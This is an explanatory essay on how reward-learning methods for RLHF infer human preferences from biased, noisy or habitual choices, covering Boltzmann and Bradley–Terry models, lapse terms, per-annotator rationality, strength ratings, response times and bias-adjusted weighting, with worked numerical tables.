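In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people because real people have several biases at once and their true rewards are unknown. Each simulated person departed from rationality in one way, such as optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, short-sightedness or Boltzmann noise. An algorithm used up to 30 of the person's actions in a small random environment to update the probability of each of 64 possible sets of rewards.

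When the machine had a correct model of the person's bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 actions, every departure from rationality except a distorted view of gains and losses improved inference at some strength. This is expected for Boltzmann noise, because the errors reveal how much rewards differ.

The machine did much worse when it treated everyone as a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 10. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases, and the machine could have done better by ignoring the choices. Part of the damage probably came from overconfidence, since with a lower β the machine would have treated each odd choice as weaker evidence.

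### The short-sighted chooser

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person on a grid can go to a nearby reward or a distant one. If the person looks at most four steps ahead, they see only the nearby reward and go there. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one is worth 4, but the machine initially assigns equal probability to the distant one being worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The table shows its updated probabilities after the person goes to the nearby reward, if its model uses a β of 1 and we ignore the cost of travel.

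| Value of distant reward | Before any trips | After one trip | After three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 4 (true value) | 20% | 3% | 0.02% |

A machine that accounted for the short-sightedness would leave all five probabilities at 20%, because this person would make the same trip whatever the distant reward was worth.

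Short-sightedness can also make rewards easier to infer. Suppose the distant reward is worth 4, and the machine has to infer whether the nearby one is worth 1 or 0. A rational person heads for the distant reward in both cases, so the machine can't tell the cases apart from their route. In Chan and colleagues' grid, a person who looked five steps ahead went to the nearby reward only if it was worth something, so the machine could tell from a single trip.

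The same effect appeared in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. The simulation had four possible sets of rewards, so a guess would give the true set a probability of 25%.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Typical probability given to the true rewards |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their rewards. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their rewards.

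These benefits depend on knowing the bias, which is easy in a simulation. But in many cases, a machine given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice.

### Consistent mistakes in a cooking game

Real people's mistakes also tend to repeat. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) studied recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They tried to predict each player's next action from the game's known goal. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in all three kitchens.

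They illustrate the problem with a person who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Suppose the Boltzmann formula gives A a probability of 10% each day. The chance of four days of A is then 1 in 10,000, yet the formula still gives A only a 10% chance on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent.

Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, so that a person draws one way of behaving and keeps to it. For example, suppose 10% of people have A as their usual route, and everyone takes their usual route on 95% of days. After a person takes A for four days, the model gives A a 95% probability on the fifth. This resembles a random preference model in which each draw lasts for the whole game. In *Overcooked*, their model predicted players' actions nearly as well as a program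 trained on far more human play.

Laidlaw and Dragan did not test whether the new model infers rewards better, since they already knew the goal. Inferring rewards is harder than predicting choices because a person who keeps taking route A may be following a habit or may like the scenery. A model that allows for habits can correctly predict the person's choice on the fifth day without determining which explanation is true.

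### Recent tests with people

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided the problem of unknown rewards by teaching people a reward. Participants learned a delivery game in which they lost 1 point for each move, earned 1 for a coin and earned 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths, and the researchers checked whether a machine could recover the point values from their answers.

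The usual model assumes that people prefer the path with more points. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, scoring −2, while another makes three moves towards the goal, scoring −3. The first path scores one point more but leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second. Someone who thinks ahead will prefer the second path, and a machine that compares only the points may infer from that choice that coins are bad.

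Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer in a way that fit the machine's model. Showing people the relevant totals beside each path brought their choices closer to the model and generally improved the inferred rewards. This is impractical outside an experiment because it requires already knowing the reward.

They also trained people to judge paths either by points or by how far each path fell short of the best possible play. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training brought choices closer to the intended model. But only training on the shortfall improved the inferred rewards, while training on points led to comparatively poor inferences. A better fit to the assumed model therefore doesn't guarantee better inference. When people moved to a different game, only the training on points still had a significant effect, perhaps because the other method was tiring.

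*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested the Bradley–Terry model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. If the model is right, then for any three chatbots A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds broke this rule. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

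The violation is real but small. It may also come from disagreement, since the votes combine many people and prompts. Even a good fit would not have shown that the scores reflect what people value. If voters are drawn to a familiar format, and this adds a fixed amount to each chatbot's score, the Bradley–Terry model will fit perfectly, but the inferred reward will include the effect of the format.

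### Three explanations for one percentage

Xing's model of a choice helps to explain why corrections are difficult:

log-odds = η + β × reward gap

Here β is lower when the relevant difference is harder to notice, and η is the influence of something other than the reward, such as the order of the replies. If an annotator picks a long reply over a short one 70% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 0.85.

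| Explanation | Reward gap, long minus short | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers the long reply | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly prefers the long reply, but its advantage is hard to see | 3.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prefers the short reply, but length draws them to the other | −1 | 1 | 1.85 |

All three rows predict the same choices, however many times the annotator answers. Xing proves more generally that for any set of rewards and any values of β, some set of pulls will reproduce the observed percentages exactly. More data or a larger reward model can't solve the problem without further assumptions.

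Xing describes the first kind of comparison as hard because the options are close, and the second because the difference is hidden. Learning about a hidden difference takes many choices, even when β is known and nothing else influences the choices. If β times the gap is 0.1, a machine needs at least 324 choices to identify the better option with an error rate of at most 5%, and halving β quadruples that number.

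### A constant lapse rate

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × Boltzmann probability + 0.05

The correction is meant to account for the errors people make however large the difference in reward, which experiments on trembles have also found. It needs no extra data, but it assumes that everyone has the same lapse rate.

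Christiano and colleagues report that their changes to the basic method helped in early experiments. In later tests they removed several parts of the method one at a time, but they did not list the lapse term among them. Those tests also used synthetic answers that always matched the true reward, so there were no lapses to correct. The benefit of the lapse term alone is therefore unknown.

Including a lapse rate that is too high can do more harm than leaving it out. Suppose a person has a β of 1 and lapses on only 2% of choices, about as often as participants did in several experiments with easy questions.

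| True gap | Inferred with no lapse term | Inferred with a 10% lapse term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 4.93 |
| 4 | 3.56 | No finite gap fits |

With a gap of 4, this person picks the better option 97% of the time, but the model that assumes 10% lapses can't predict more than 95%. The contractors who compared the clips may have lapsed more often, since they typically spent only three to five seconds on a comparison. Developers could estimate the lapse rate from easy questions instead of assuming it.

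A lapse term stops a few careless answers from shrinking large gaps in inferred reward. It doesn't correct a bias that affects most answers, because it assumes that lapses favour neither option.

### A separate β for each annotator

Giving each annotator their own β prevents careless people from distorting the rewards inferred from careful ones. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same rewards, but Ann's β is 3 and Ben's is 0.5. When two options differ in reward by 1, their combined choices favour the better option 79% of the time, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices gives a gap of 1.31. When the options differ by 2, the share is 86% and the inferred gap is 1.85. The second inferred gap is only 1.4 times the first, when it should be twice as large. Fitting a separate β for each person would recover the correct ratio.

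This works only if Ann and Ben share the same rewards and judge enough of the same pairs. *PEBS* (2026) warns that a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled answers describes an average annotator who matches no individual. *PEBS* adjusts the scores for each annotator but pulls the adjustments towards the group average, which limits the error when an annotator has given few answers.

Someone with unusual values is a harder case, because a model that assumes everyone has the same rewards will treat them as unreliable. Allowing rewards to differ too requires richer data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two replies can't identify different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

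*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that a single β per person also misses changes between contexts. This criticism is supported by evidence that people's βs in different tasks are only weakly related. Some researchers therefore let β vary with the context or the type of feedback. For example, a person may be good at judging which of two drivers is better but bad at demonstrating how to drive. If the same rewards guide both the judgments and the demonstrations, a machine can estimate the ratio of the two βs. But if the person has a different goal when demonstrating than when comparing drivers, the machine will wrongly treat that difference as noise.

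### Strength ratings and agreement

Annotators can also state how strongly they prefer a reply. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, a machine can infer that B is probably better than C without a direct comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by strength and fits larger reward gaps to the stronger ones. It compares strength ratings only within each annotator's answers, so one person's "clear" preference need not mean the same as another's.

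They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbots' replies and called each preference clear or slight. Every comparison had four judgements. The table shows the change in accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, compared with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method.

| Measure of strength | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the four judgements | +3.0 points |
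| Stated strength | +0.6 points (not statistically significant) |

Stated preference strength may have helped little because people judge it inconsistently, or because the method needs both clear and slight preferences from the same person and these were unevenly distributed. Agreement between people was more useful, but measuring it requires several judgements per comparison. Low agreement can also reflect differences between people as well as noise, so it need not mean that anyone's preference is weak.

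Strength ratings could distinguish the first two explanations for the 70% figure if the annotator sometimes noticed the long reply's advantage and reported a clear preference when they did. The ratings wouldn't reveal the third, because someone drawn to long replies could sincerely report a clear preference for them.

### Response times

Response times cost almost nothing to collect and give information about strong preferences that choices barely reveal. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With the threshold set to 1, the model implies that

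reward gap = average choice / average decision time

| Reward gap | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the gap grows from 3 to 4, the choice probability changes by about a fifth of a percentage point, but the decision time falls by a quarter. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method avoids this exponential growth. Their method also did better on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images.

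Response times can also help distinguish caution from strength of preference. If two people choose A equally often but one takes longer, the model implies that the slower person is more cautious and has a weaker preference.

But response times also include reading time. If reading takes 0.25 units of time and a machine fails to subtract it, dividing the average choice by the total time would shrink a gap of 4 to 2, but a gap of 0.5 only to 0.39. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method to tolerate small errors of this kind. They note that reading time may depend on the text, which makes long replies a particular problem.

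In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, adding response times reduced the data needed to match the ordinary method's performance to 61% to 83% of the original amount. Response times did not help on MultiPref, which used real annotators. Those annotators had also rated categories and written justifications, which may have obscured how long they spent on the choice itself.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new person's rewards from choices alone, but can if it also has the person's response times. The proof assumes that people follow a drift-diffusion model with known thresholds. Even then, a slow answer could mean that the replies are nearly equal or that their differences are hard to see.

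### Lowering β for choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed in May 2026 that a language model should check each human choice for signs of bias. If it gives a probability D that the choice reflects a bias, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before β falls below one half, and k sets how steeply β falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05.

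One example from Horter and colleagues describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They look for bias in the answer as well as in the question, so someone who answers correctly keeps a high β.

They tested the method on about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, with simulated annotators who usually chose the biased answer. They used the resulting reward model to train a chatbot and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer.

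| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Fixed β of 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training. Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, since changing β equally for all choices only rescales the rewards.

The improvement comes from information that the checker adds to the annotators' choices. Suppose the annotators choose the biased answer 75% of the time, and the checker assigns those choices a β of 0.05 and the others a β of 0.95. The fitted reward is then about 2.5 higher for the unbiased answer, even though the annotators chose it only a quarter of the time. The chatbot's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the biases that the checker identified more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four biases on which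 the checker performed close to chance.

The checker also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its errors. Such examples are available for puzzles with right answers, but not for many questions about values. If the majority held an unusual value rather than a bias, the same calculation would override that value. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have documented less rational behaviour. Their study used simulated annotators, so it did not test whether a checker can recognise those situations among real people's choices.

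### Measurements that separate the explanations

Repeating a question shows whether a person's errors vary, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. Changing one feature of the comparison can reveal more. For the annotator who picks the long reply 70% of the time, a developer could make the replies equally long without changing their substance, or point out the important difference between the original replies. The table shows how often the annotator would pick the originally longer reply after each change, assuming that equal length removes the pull η and the explanation raises β to 1.

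| Explanation | Replies made equally long | Difference pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Slight preference | 70% | 70% |
| Strong preference, hidden advantage | 70% | 97% |
| Prefers the short reply, drawn by length | 27% | 70% |

Xing recommends experiments that vary how much time, information or AI assistance annotators have. These experiments require new answers, so developers can't run them on existing datasets.

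The table also assumes that length has no value of its own. If the annotator likes detail, making the replies equally long removes something they care about, so a fall to 27% could reflect either a bias or a preference for detail. A developer could ask the annotator, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that did not exist.
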